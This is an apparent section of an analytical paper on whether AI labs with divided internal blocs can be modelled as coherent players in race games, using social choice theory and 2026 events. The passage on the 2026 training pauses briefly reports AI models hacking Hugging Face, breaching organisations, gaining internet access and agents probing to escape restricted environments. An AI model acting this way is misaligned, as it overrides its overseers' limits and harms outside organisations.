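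Einer Elhauge, whose 2005 article Hart and Zingales regard as the closest to their own, noticed that takeovers can push companies to maximise profit even when their shareholders would prefer otherwise. A lab that gives up $10 billion to benefit others is worth more to a buyer who would keep the money. If he is right, outside pressure may produce the behaviour that the owners' shared goal was supposed to explain.

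### Selection by competition

In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that economists could predict what companies do without assuming that anyone in them tries to maximise profit. The future is too uncertain for managers to know which policy would be most profitable. But companies that lose money close, and others copy the survivors. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving later, without knowing their plans.

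Kenneth Waltz made a similar argument about states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). States have no higher government to protect them, so those that neglect their security suffer for it, and others imitate the successful ones. He expected this competition to make rivals more alike.

Debra Satz and John Ferejohn generalised the idea in a 1994 article. According to *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn* (Protevi, 2016), they denied that rational choice theory has to describe anybody's psychology. In some settings, the analyst assigns interests to whoever occupies a position, and the strong constraints on that position explain the behaviour. They thought this was why economists have had more success explaining companies than consumers. A competitive market forces companies that keep wasting money to close, but puts no such pressure on shoppers.

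If they are right, an analyst can ignore a lab's internal blocs, because a cautious chief executive and a reckless one would adopt the same policy. Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, adds that such explanations may show why a pattern of behaviour is robust without showing how it began. If a lab started racing because its founder enjoyed speed, competition would explain only why a more careful successor could not slow it down.

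Competition can also make a lab's choice coherent while leaving it more than one option. Suppose rivals make a pause unviable for the three-bloc lab, whose majority preferences form a cycle. The lab must then choose between limited and full release, and limited release wins by two votes to one. If instead customers refuse restricted models, the lab chooses full release over a pause. Removing any one option breaks the cycle, but the analyst still has to know the blocs' preferences to predict the result.

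Competition may not constrain AI labs so tightly. In Alchian's account, companies needed only to make a profit, not the largest possible profit, so several policies could survive. Selection also takes time and works best among many competitors, but there are only a handful of leading labs, and investors can cover their losses for years. Waltz warned that his theory was not a theory of foreign policy, meaning that it could describe the pressures on a state without predicting each of its decisions. Ferejohn and Satz later allowed that a single mechanism governing choice might hold only in certain kinds of situation.

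The selection argument makes the testable prediction that labs in similar competitive positions will act alike, and that none will slow down alone if that gives its rivals an advantage.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of competing AI companies endorsed the main premise of this argument in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than anyone could understand or control, and that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace.

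akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the signatory list from 28 July, counted 1,134 people, of whom 267 signed anonymously. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported supportive statements from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google had not yet responded, and Meta declined to comment, so its chief scientist's signature is a poor guide to the policy of a company that Mark Zuckerberg controls.

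If the signatories were right about the pressure, their letter is evidence for the selection argument. Senior people at rival labs wanted the option of going slower, but their employers kept racing. Players in a prisoner's dilemma do the same, even though they would all prefer mutual care. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, hoped the letter would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Such knowledge would help in a coordination game, where each lab will be careful if it expects the others to be, but would achieve little in a prisoner's dilemma without some means of enforcement.

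But the letter does not show that the signatories shared a goal. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes several who signed with reservations. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, notes that the request was to prepare for a possible slowdown, not to begin one, which let people with different views sign. It also made the letter easy for a company to endorse.

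### The pauses of 2026

The labs' pauses are better evidence, because the labs had to give something up to make them. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training in the second half of 2026. In the table below, reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, and pretraining is the long initial stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities.

| Announced | Lab | What it stopped | For how long | Reason it gave |
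|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | two weeks | its models had hacked Hugging Face, and its next model might be dangerous in cyberattacks |
| August | Anthropic | higher-risk training environments and external cyber evaluations | several weeks for the training | security and alignment work |
| September | OpenAI | training of its most capable models | 11 days | a research model had gained limited internet access |
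| November | Anthropic | pretraining of its next model | at least six weeks | a higher standard of security and alignment |

None of these was a complete halt. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*), but smaller training runs and product work continued (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Anthropic's measures that month, which it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, followed its July disclosure that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

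These pauses might mean that competition leaves a lab more than one workable policy, and that its internal preferences help decide which it chooses. Alternatively, the terms of competition might have changed so that pausing was the sensible course for any lab in that position, whatever its people wanted.

A change in the terms OpenAI faced explains its pauses fairly well. A company whose models have just broken into another company's systems could face lawsuits, regulation and lost customers if it happens again, so even an owner who cares only about money might stop training to fix the company's security. The September pause ended once OpenAI had done that. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that teams of AI agents tried to break out of the company's restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these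 and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after it had stopped, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI said that its caution had set it back. It wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In November, it said that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). A company has an obvious reason to describe its own caution this way. Still, OpenAI accepted whatever disadvantage resulted without a promise from any rival to do the same.

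Anthropic's November delay is harder to explain by changed terms. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported Amodei as saying that no incident or credible concern about one had caused it. He called six weeks substantial because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay risked about half of its lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the delay, Amodei (2026) adds that the company had often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead to act in line with its mission. Yet on 19 November it completed the largest initial public offering on record, raising $81 billion. If Amodei's account is accurate, a lab can stay in business without always following the policy that is best for it commercially.

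Outsiders can't easily check that account. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that only Anthropic knew the original start date and only it will decide when its security is good enough. The post also says that the company's share prospectus, filed in October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to protect its model weights from theft. The disclosure makes the delay more believable, since false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. But it also suggests a commercial motive, because a lab whose weights are stolen loses what it spent on training them.

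Other facts make the delay look like less of a sacrifice. Smaller research projects continued and were meant to make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches concludes that investors did not see the delay as a cost, but acknowledges that it is unclear how much of the rise was due to Amodei's essay, because a change to stock indexes forced some funds to buy the shares that day.

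The prediction that similar labs act alike did badly that autumn. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), around the time that Anthropic was postponing its next training run. Google has a large and profitable business outside AI, so a defender of the selection argument could reasonably reply that its position is different. But if every difference in behaviour is attributed to a difference in position, the argument no longer predicts anything.

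Anthropic's rule about its newest models gives a rough idea of how much room competition leaves a developer for caution. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading lab to wait 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei may also want to try a short wait first, since he has said that it could become longer. If UNN is right, though, Anthropic would prefer to wait two or three months but can manage only about two weeks unless its rivals have to wait too.

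Both companies also tried to change the terms of competition. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reported that on 30 November, the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI called for shared safety standards, partly so that careful developers would not be at a disadvantage. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected that regulating leading labs lets established companies write the rules and shut others out. If he is right, a lab with no interest in safety might support the same rules, so a call for regulation is weak evidence of what the people at a lab value.

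Amodei argues that competition can reward caution. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he tells them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He claims those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice, and he calls this a race to the top. He is describing his own strategy, so his claim needs independent support. But if he is right even occasionally, a modeller can't assume that competition always favours speed, because labs compete for researchers as well as customers.

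Evidence from 2026 suggests that a leading lab can slow down alone for a few weeks, and that what its leaders and staff want affects whether it does. Much longer delays may be different. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. No lab has shown that it could sustain anything close to that alone. Ignoring labs' internal politics is therefore less likely to cause errors in a model of whether labs race or stop for years than in a model of whether one lab will delay its next training run until January.

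### Groups and individuals in experiments

Psychologists and economists have tested whether groups play games differently from individuals. In a typical experiment, two groups of three play a prisoner's dilemma against each other, and each group discusses the game in a separate room until its members agree on a move. In the comparison condition, one person plays against another.

Tim Wildschut and colleagues combined 130 such comparisons in a 2003 meta-analysis, from games in which players have reasons both to cooperate and to compete. Groups generally competed more than individuals did. The researchers attributed this to greater fear of what the other group would do and greater greed for the gains from exploiting it. The difference was larger when the conflict of interest was severe, when the two sides could communicate freely, and when each group made one joint decision instead of letting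 its members choose separately. It was smaller when the experimenters had the opponent reciprocate both cooperation and competition.

Two reviews from 2012 found a similar pattern in a wider range of games. Tamar Kugler, Edgar Kausel and Martin Kocher concluded that groups come closer than individuals to the choices that game theory predicts for rational players. Gary Charness and Matthias Sutter summed up their review in its title, *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*. Groups also make fewer reasoning errors. One experiment used a puzzle in which people tend to judge two things together more likely than one of them alone, which can't be true. More than half of those who answered alone made this mistake, compared with about a quarter of groups of three.

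These results support modelling a lab as a rational player, but they are less encouraging about safety, since a group that reasons well and distrusts its rival will race in a prisoner's dilemma. A lab's leadership team may be quicker to race than most of its members would be if deciding alone.

However, members of the same group in these experiments usually earn the same amount. They may disagree about how to play, but they have no reason to disagree about what they want, so the experiments exclude the conflicting goals that make labs hard to model. Haney and colleagues, by contrast, paid each adviser for a different policy, and the results depended on the voting rule and on who made the proposals. Labs give many of their employees shares, which brings their financial interests closer together, but shares reward them for what the company earns, not for the harm it avoids causing to others.

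## Adding up utilities when members disagree about risk

A lab whose blocs want different things may still have a consistent ranking if its aggregation rule counts how strongly each bloc cares. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers rules that use only rankings. Suppose the three blocs report utilities instead.

| Bloc | Pause | Limited release | Full release |
|---|---|---|---|
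| Safety | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Policy | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Commercial | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 13 | 16 | 15 |

The blocs rank the options as they did in the majority cycle, but the totals put limited release first, full release second and a pause last. Like Borda scores, these totals can't form a cycle, but unlike Borda scores, they stay the same when the available options change. If a regulator bans full release, limited release still has 16 and a pause still has 13.

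Adding utilities avoids Arrow's theorem because it violates independence as he defined it. If the safety bloc's utility for a limited release fell from 6 to 4, full release would win by 15 to 14, even though no bloc had changed its ranking. That seems acceptable, because the safety bloc would have less to gain from the restrictions.

Besides measuring strength of feeling within each bloc, the lab needs an exchange rate between one bloc's units and another's, because the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary. The numbers 6, 0 and 20 describe the commercial bloc's preferences just as well as 3, 0 and 10. With the larger numbers, full release wins easily, with 25 against 16 for each alternative. Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds for rules that use measured utilities without comparing them between people.

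### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a group must have such exchange rates if it meets three conditions:

- Every member maximises expected utility.
- The group also maximises expected utility, using the same probabilities as its members.
- If every member is indifferent between two options, so is the group.

The group's utility is then a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin (1994) writes this as u = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + b, where the a's are the weights and b is a constant that affects no choice. As *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes, Harsanyi's 1955 version required only that the group be indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. That allows a negative weight, which would mean that the group treats one member's gain as a loss. Requiring the group also to strictly prefer an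 option whenever all its members do removes the need for negative weights.

The proof takes two steps. If two options give every member the same expected utility, all the members are indifferent between them, so the group is too. The group's utility therefore depends only on the list of its members' expected utilities.

If a fair coin decides between two options, each member's expected utility is the average of that member's utilities from the two options, and the same is true of the group. If the coin is biased, the averages are weighted by its probabilities. The function that turns a list of members' utilities into the group's utility must therefore preserve weighted averages, so it has to be a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant.

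Harsanyi's derivation of the weighted sum assumes that the group maximises expected utility, which a lab might not do. Suppose one policy gives the safety bloc 10 and the commercial bloc 0, a second does the reverse, and a compromise gives each of them 5. Both blocs are indifferent between the compromise and a coin toss between the two extremes, so the lab must be too. Many boards would choose the compromise, if only to stop the losing side from resigning. Peter Diamond raised a related objection in 1967. With equal weights, the group must also be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving one side everything, which seems unfair.

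Harsanyi's theorem also deals with only one set of members' preferences at a time. If a director changes her mind, the theorem doesn't require the weights to stay the same. Arrow, by contrast, wanted a single rule for every profile of preferences. Mongin proved a counterpart of Harsanyi's theorem for rules that cover many profiles, but the original is enough for a race model that holds preferences fixed.

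### Where a lab's weights could come from

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights, so a modeller has to base them on facts about the lab, and rank is an obvious one to use. If the chief executive has a weight of one and everyone else has a weight of zero, the chief executive is a dictator in Arrow's sense, but usually several senior people have nonzero weights.

Votes are another source of weights, although a simple majority vote ignores how strongly members hold their preferences. Voting resembles a weighted sum only if members trade votes. For example, the commercial bloc might support identity checks it mildly dislikes in return for the safety bloc's vote on a launch date.

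People who threaten to leave carry weight if the lab needs them and they have somewhere to go, as OpenAI's employees did in November 2023. That weight varies with the issue, since the same people might not resign over a shorter safety test.

Side payments give the clearest exchange rate between the blocs' utilities. Suppose the blocs can trade computing time, each values an extra hour equally however many it already has, and the utilities in the table measure how many thousand hours each would give up for an outcome. Suppose also that the commercial bloc has the authority to order a full release. Compared with that, a limited release is worth 10,000 hours less to the commercial bloc, but 6,000 more to the safety bloc and 5,000 more to the policy bloc. The safety and policy blocs can together give the commercial bloc 10,500 hours in return for a limited release, and all three gain.

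Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that neighbouring businesses in a dispute will reach the outcome with the highest total value whoever has the legal right, which affects only who pays. If the same were true of the blocs in a lab, a modeller could treat the lab as a unitary actor without knowing who was in charge.

But the blocs have to trust one another to keep their side of a bargain. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received it. Staff who expect such a promise to be broken have little reason to give up a safeguard today in exchange for one.

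### When the members' probabilities differ

Harsanyi's assumption that everyone uses the same probabilities is hard to accept for AI, where people disagree about what a new model can do. Suppose a lab has two directors and a new model that may or may not be powerful. Holding it back gives each director a utility of 0.

| Director | Chance that the model is powerful | Utility of release if powerful | Utility of release if weak | Expected utility of release |
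|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | +10 | −20 | +7 |
| 2 | 10% | −20 | +10 | +7 |

Director 1 wants to sell a powerful model but fears the embarrassment of releasing a weak one. Director 2 is happy to sell a weak model but thinks a powerful one would help criminals. Each expects a utility of +7 from release, so both vote for it. But their utilities add up to −10 whether the model is powerful or weak. A lab that added them with equal weight would hold the model back, however likely it thought the model was to be powerful, even though both directors want to release it.

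Unequal weights can lead the lab to release the model only if they are very unequal. Let w be director 1's share of the weight. Release is then worth 30w − 20 to the lab if the model is powerful, and 10 − 30w if it is weak. Neither value is positive when w is between one third and two thirds. If the lab also averages the directors' probabilities using the same shares, one director needs more than about 82 per cent of the weight for the lab to release the model.

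No other formula solves the general problem. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation*, studied groups that form a shared belief and a shared set of values, then maximise expected utility. They imposed three conditions:

- The group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on its members' values.
- If all the members hold the same belief, the group holds it too.
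- The group never chooses an option when its members would all prefer another that is available.

They proved that the group must then take its beliefs from a single member.

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar result without requiring the group to combine beliefs and values separately. He used Leonard Savage's theory of choice, in which each person has their own probabilities and utilities. He also assumed affine independence, which roughly means that no member's probabilities or utilities are a weighted combination of the others'. Under these assumptions, if the group follows its members whenever they all agree, only dictatorial rules are possible.

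Even dictatorship fails under a stronger version of unanimity, which requires the group to adopt any member's strict preference if no other member prefers the opposite. If the dictator is indifferent between two options and another member's preference is unopposed, the group must follow that member. In another article, Mongin notes that this impossibility disappears if all the members have identical probabilities or identical utilities. He also stresses that the results depend on technical assumptions, without which unexpected possibilities appear.

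A pair of bets shows why the lab's beliefs are incoherent. Suppose the lab respects every agreement between its directors by adding up their expected utilities with equal weight. It considers two contracts, each of which pays only if the model proves powerful. Both directors value the first contract's payment at 1, but one puts the chance of payment at 0.9 and the other at 0.1. Their expected utilities add up to 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, half of the 2 they would total if payment were certain. The lab therefore treats this contract as if the chance of payment were 50 per cent.

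The second contract's payment is worth 3 to director 1 and 1 to director 2. Weighted by each director's own probability of receiving it, the payment is worth 2.8 in total, compared with 4 if it were certain, so the lab behaves as if the chance were 70 per cent. The lab therefore has no single probability for the event, even though the event is the same in both contracts. The apparent probability stays the same for every payment only if one director has all the weight, the directors agree on the probability, or they value the payments in the same proportions.

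The last exception supports modelling a lab as a unitary actor. If directors agree on the value of every outcome and differ only about the odds, the lab can average their probabilities. Any option that is better on each director's probabilities is also better on the average, so the lab never goes against a preference they all share. *Why They Disagree* found that differences in forecasts accounted for more of the divergence in AI debates than differences in value judgements did, so some labs may be close to this case. But two people can dread the same disaster and still disagree about how much revenue would justify a 1 per cent chance of it.

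### Whether such an agreement should count

Some theorists blame the impossibility on the demand that a group respect every agreement. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, so he prefers to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is better than five in six. They can't both have such a high chance, and if they had similar beliefs they wouldn't agree to duel.

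Gilboa and colleagues argue that society can't justify the duel by appealing to the duellists' agreement, because they agree only as a result of two disagreements that cancel out. They don't claim that the duel should not take place. Howard Raiffa made a similar argument in 1968 about a panel of experts who all prefer one option, although their average probabilities and average utilities together favour another. He thought the averages were the better guide.

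Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity, meaning that people share a preference but have different reasons for it. He argues that a preference alone gives an observer no reason to favour an option. People may prefer a new bridge, for instance, without having thought about how it will redirect trade. The observer needs the reasons behind the preferences, and when these conflict, the agreement doesn't justify choosing the option. His objection applies even when everyone is rational and can defend their preferences.

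Gilboa and colleagues therefore limit the unanimity condition to options for which everyone agrees on the probabilities of all the relevant events. If all the members are indifferent between two such options, the group must be too. They prove that this holds exactly when the group's utility and probabilities are each a weighted sum of its members'. The theorem assumes that people can keep dividing events into less likely ones, for example by imagining more coin tosses.

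A condition about shared beliefs also governs beliefs that people don't share. The proof begins with an event to which everyone gives a probability of one half. Members are all indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't, so the group must be indifferent too, and must therefore give the event a probability of one half. The rest of the proof extends this to every other event.

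The weights on beliefs need not match the weights on utilities. A lab could rely mostly on its safety researchers to estimate a danger, then count every bloc equally when deciding how much danger to accept. That seems a sensible way to run a lab. (The theorem also permits a dictator, and Gilboa and colleagues point out that ruling one out takes further conditions.)

Even the limited condition can lead to a bad decision. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses "complementary ignorance", where people agree on a probability only because each of them knows something the others don't. Suppose an attack on a model works only if the model has two flaws. Two engineers have each found a different flaw, and each thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other flaw exists. Both therefore think the attack has a 10 per cent chance of working, and both favour release. If they shared their findings,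 they would know that the attack would work.

These arguments concern what a group ought to prefer, but a race model has to predict what a lab will do. The two directors who each expect +7 will release the model, because boards count votes and seldom ask whether the reasons match. A modeller who represents that lab by a weighted sum of the directors' utilities and an average of their beliefs will get a coherent player but predict the wrong decision. The combined utility function suits a lab where one team sets an official estimate of the risk before anyone discusses how much risk is acceptable, and where that process can overrule the directors even when they all agree.

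### How far apart the estimates are

AI researchers disagree enough about the risk of catastrophe for this to matter. The newest large survey to ask them for probabilities was run by AI Impacts, a research group that has done such surveys since 2016. It collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at leading venues in 2023. About a tenth replied.

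Respondents estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10 per cent and the mean about 18 per cent. Among the 1,489 people who answered some version of the question, 51 per cent gave at least 10 per cent and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. In the previous survey, from 2023, answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

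Even if people with these beliefs shared all their values, their choice as a group could depend on whether they voted or averaged their estimates. Suppose everyone gives developing advanced AI a utility of +1 if it goes well and −6 if it ends in catastrophe, compared with 0 for not developing it. Going ahead is then worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is below one in seven, or about 14 per cent. At least half of the respondents would go ahead, because the median estimate is 10 per cent. A group that averaged the estimates would stop, because the mean is 18 per cent. A few very high estimates pull up the mean but have no extra effect on a vote. Both methods follow the members' choice when it is unanimous, so which one to use depends on how the group actually makes decisions.

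The figures are only a rough guide. People at the leading labs are probably under-represented, according to Portfolio.hu, because those labs now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found its names. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the survey's questions were written from the perspective of people who already worry about existential risk. If others refused for the same reason, the estimates may be too high.

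A smaller, more recent survey did not measure probabilities, so respondents who gave the same answer may have had very different probabilities in mind. Cybernews, a technology news site, questioned 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30 per cent thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33 per cent thought it somewhat plausible, and 8 per cent thought it not at all plausible.

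Public estimates from people at the labs also vary, but each refers to something slightly different:

- Dario Amodei has given 10 to 25 per cent to something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports.
- Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, gives human extinction more than 10 per cent within a decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).
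- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts extinction at 10 per cent or more, a figure he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).
- Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about 50 per cent.
- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gives 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. This figure and Irving's come from *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

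Amodei and Hubinger work at the same company, and their estimates don't show that they disagree. Williams might give a much lower number if he expected regulation. The list is also skewed towards people who are worried. Irving and Nanda gave their estimates in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit. Palisade recruited interviewees through its own contacts and admits that safety team members are over-represented, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. None of these sources measures how much the people who decide on releases at any one lab disagree.

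Discussion does not seem to remove these differences. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational people who start with the same probabilities can't go on disagreeing once their estimates are common knowledge. AI researchers have argued about risk in public for years and still disagree, so either they started with different probabilities or they don't revise their beliefs as the theorem requires. In both cases, a modeller can't assume shared probabilities.

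### What economists learned from couples

A shift in power inside a lab can change the blocs' weights, and therefore the lab's choice, even if each bloc's utilities stay the same. In the table at the start of this section, if a rival's launch makes investors nervous and raises the commercial bloc's weight from 1 to 1.5, full release wins with 20, against 16 for a limited release and 14.5 for a pause. If an accident instead doubles the safety bloc's weight, a pause wins with 23, against 22 for a limited release and 15 for a full one.

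Economists have studied a similar problem in households. In the unitary model, a household spends its income as if it were one person with one utility function. In the collective model, the adults have separate utility functions and choose efficiently, meaning no other affordable choice would make one better off without making another worse off. The household then acts as if it maximised a weighted sum of their utilities, but the weights may depend on prices and on who earns what. If the weights never change, the collective model becomes the unitary one.

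The unitary model makes two testable predictions. The first is income pooling, which means that a couple's spending should not change if more of their income goes to one partner but the total stays the same.

The second, which economists call symmetry, concerns prices. If a price rises and the household receives just enough extra money to stay as well off as before, the effect of bread's price on wine purchases should equal the effect of wine's price on bread purchases. This is because the lowest cost of reaching a given level of utility rises with the price of bread at a rate equal to the amount of bread the household buys, and likewise for wine. Both cross-effects therefore come from differentiating the same cost once by each price, and the order makes no difference.

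A couple's choices can violate the symmetry because a price change may also shift how much say each partner has. But the collective model limits these violations because a couple has only one balance of power. The full table of price effects must therefore equal a symmetric table plus one whose rows are all multiples of one another.

Browning and Chiappori (1998) tested these predictions in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, using a series of Canadian surveys of household spending. They rejected symmetry for two-person households but not for people living alone, and they also rejected income pooling for couples. They did not reject any of the collective model's restrictions.

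The comparison with single people is the strongest part of the test, because if symmetry had failed for them too, the fault might have been in the surveys or in the theory of consumer choice. Symmetry failed only for couples, which suggests that having two decision makers was the cause, although couples also differ from single people in other ways. The collective model's success is weaker evidence, because the model allows more kinds of behaviour and so is harder to refute.

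If two people who share a home don't spend like one person, it would be surprising if a lab with thousands of employees always behaved like one. But shifting weights are a smaller problem for a race model than a majority cycle is, because once the rival has moved, the lab has a particular set of weights, which gives it a complete ranking and a best reply. Comparing situations in which the weights differ is harder. If a racing rival strengthens the lab's commercial bloc, whether the lab prefers both sides being careful to both racing may depend on which set of weights the modeller uses.

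### Telling incoherence from new information

Browning and Chiappori could compare many households that faced different prices. A lab makes only a few major release decisions, and each involves a new model, new tests and rivals that have also advanced. If it chooses a limited release in January and a full one in June, it may have changed its mind for good reasons. OpenAI stopped some of its training in August and September 2026 after its systems had gone where they should not have, and a single coherent person who learned of this might have done the same.

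To show that a lab is incoherent, an analyst would need to compare decisions made when different people held power but little else had changed. The options, the evidence about the model's dangers and the behaviour of rivals would have to be the same, or the analyst would have to measure how they differed. Decisions made a few days apart come closest, along with decisions made before and after a change of power whose timing has nothing to do with AI, such as the death of a founder or a national election on a fixed date. A director's resignation over a frightening test result makes for a poor comparison, because the evidence changes along with who holds power.

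In economics, a distribution factor is something that shifts power within a household without changing its members' preferences or what they can afford. Bourguignon, Browning and Chiappori (2006) show in *Efficient Intra-household Allocations and Distribution Factors* that, in a couple, every distribution factor works through the same balance of power, so the ratio of any two factors' effects must be the same for every purchase.

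The same test would work for a lab with two blocs. Suppose a new voting rule adds two weeks of testing and delays publication by four weeks. If an outside job offer to the safety staff then adds one week of testing, it should delay publication by two weeks. A different ratio would mean that the blocs were not bargaining efficiently, or that something besides their power had changed.

Records of what members believed would also help show why the lab changed course. If it was responding to new evidence, its members' estimates of the danger should have changed before the decision. If the commercial bloc had instead gained power, several unrelated policies could have shifted in its favour without any change in those estimates.

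A lab's official risk estimates offer another check. Someone who learns rationally can't expect their own estimate to fall, because they would have lowered it already. Over many models, upward and downward revisions, weighted by size, should therefore roughly balance. If a lab's estimates nearly always fall as launch approaches, something besides learning is probably lowering them. The analyst would have to include shelved models, since a lab that launches only after reassuring results will show falling estimates for every model it launches.

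A lab can seem to learn badly even when its members are perfectly rational. Suppose two directors have the same values and equal weight, but one puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 80 per cent and the other at 20 per cent. They agree that a dangerous model fails a certain test 80 per cent of the time and a safe one 20 per cent of the time. If the model fails, their estimates correctly rise to 94 and 50 per cent, which average 72 per cent. A single person who started at 50 per cent, the average of the directors' original estimates, would rise to 80 per cent.

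An outsider might conclude that the lab had played down the bad result, although both directors took full account of it. To learn as one person would, the lab would have to give more weight to the director who had better predicted the failure. The first director had given the failure a 68 per cent chance and the second 32 per cent. With those numbers as the new weights, the average is exactly 80 per cent.

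## Written safety frameworks and coherence over time

A lab whose members disagree can try to make its decisions coherent by writing down in advance how it will make them. Several leading developers have published safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities a model might have and the safeguards each would require. If a lab follows its framework, a modeller can predict its safety policy without knowing what each bloc wants. This works only if the framework turns members' opinions into consistent decisions and the lab keeps to it when doing so becomes expensive.

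### The discursive dilemma

Suppose a framework requires a lab to withhold a model if and only if the model has a dangerous capability and its safeguards are inadequate. Three reviewers vote on each condition and on whether to withhold the model.

| Reviewer | The model has a dangerous capability | The safeguards are inadequate | The lab must withhold the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
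| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars first noticed it in courts with several judges, as List and Pettit (2002) explain in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. A majority of judges may find that there was a valid contract, and a different majority that the defendant's conduct would breach such a contract, while most judges still find the defendant not liable. Unlike a majority cycle, the dilemma can arise among people who want the same thing. The three reviewers accept the same rule and disagree only about the facts.

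List and Pettit proved that better voting rules cannot remove the problem. They imposed three conditions:

- The rule works for every combination of complete and consistent individual opinions.
- Every member's opinion counts equally.
- The group's verdict on a statement depends only on its members' verdicts on that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

No rule that meets all three always gives the group a complete and consistent set of judgments that includes everything its other judgments imply.

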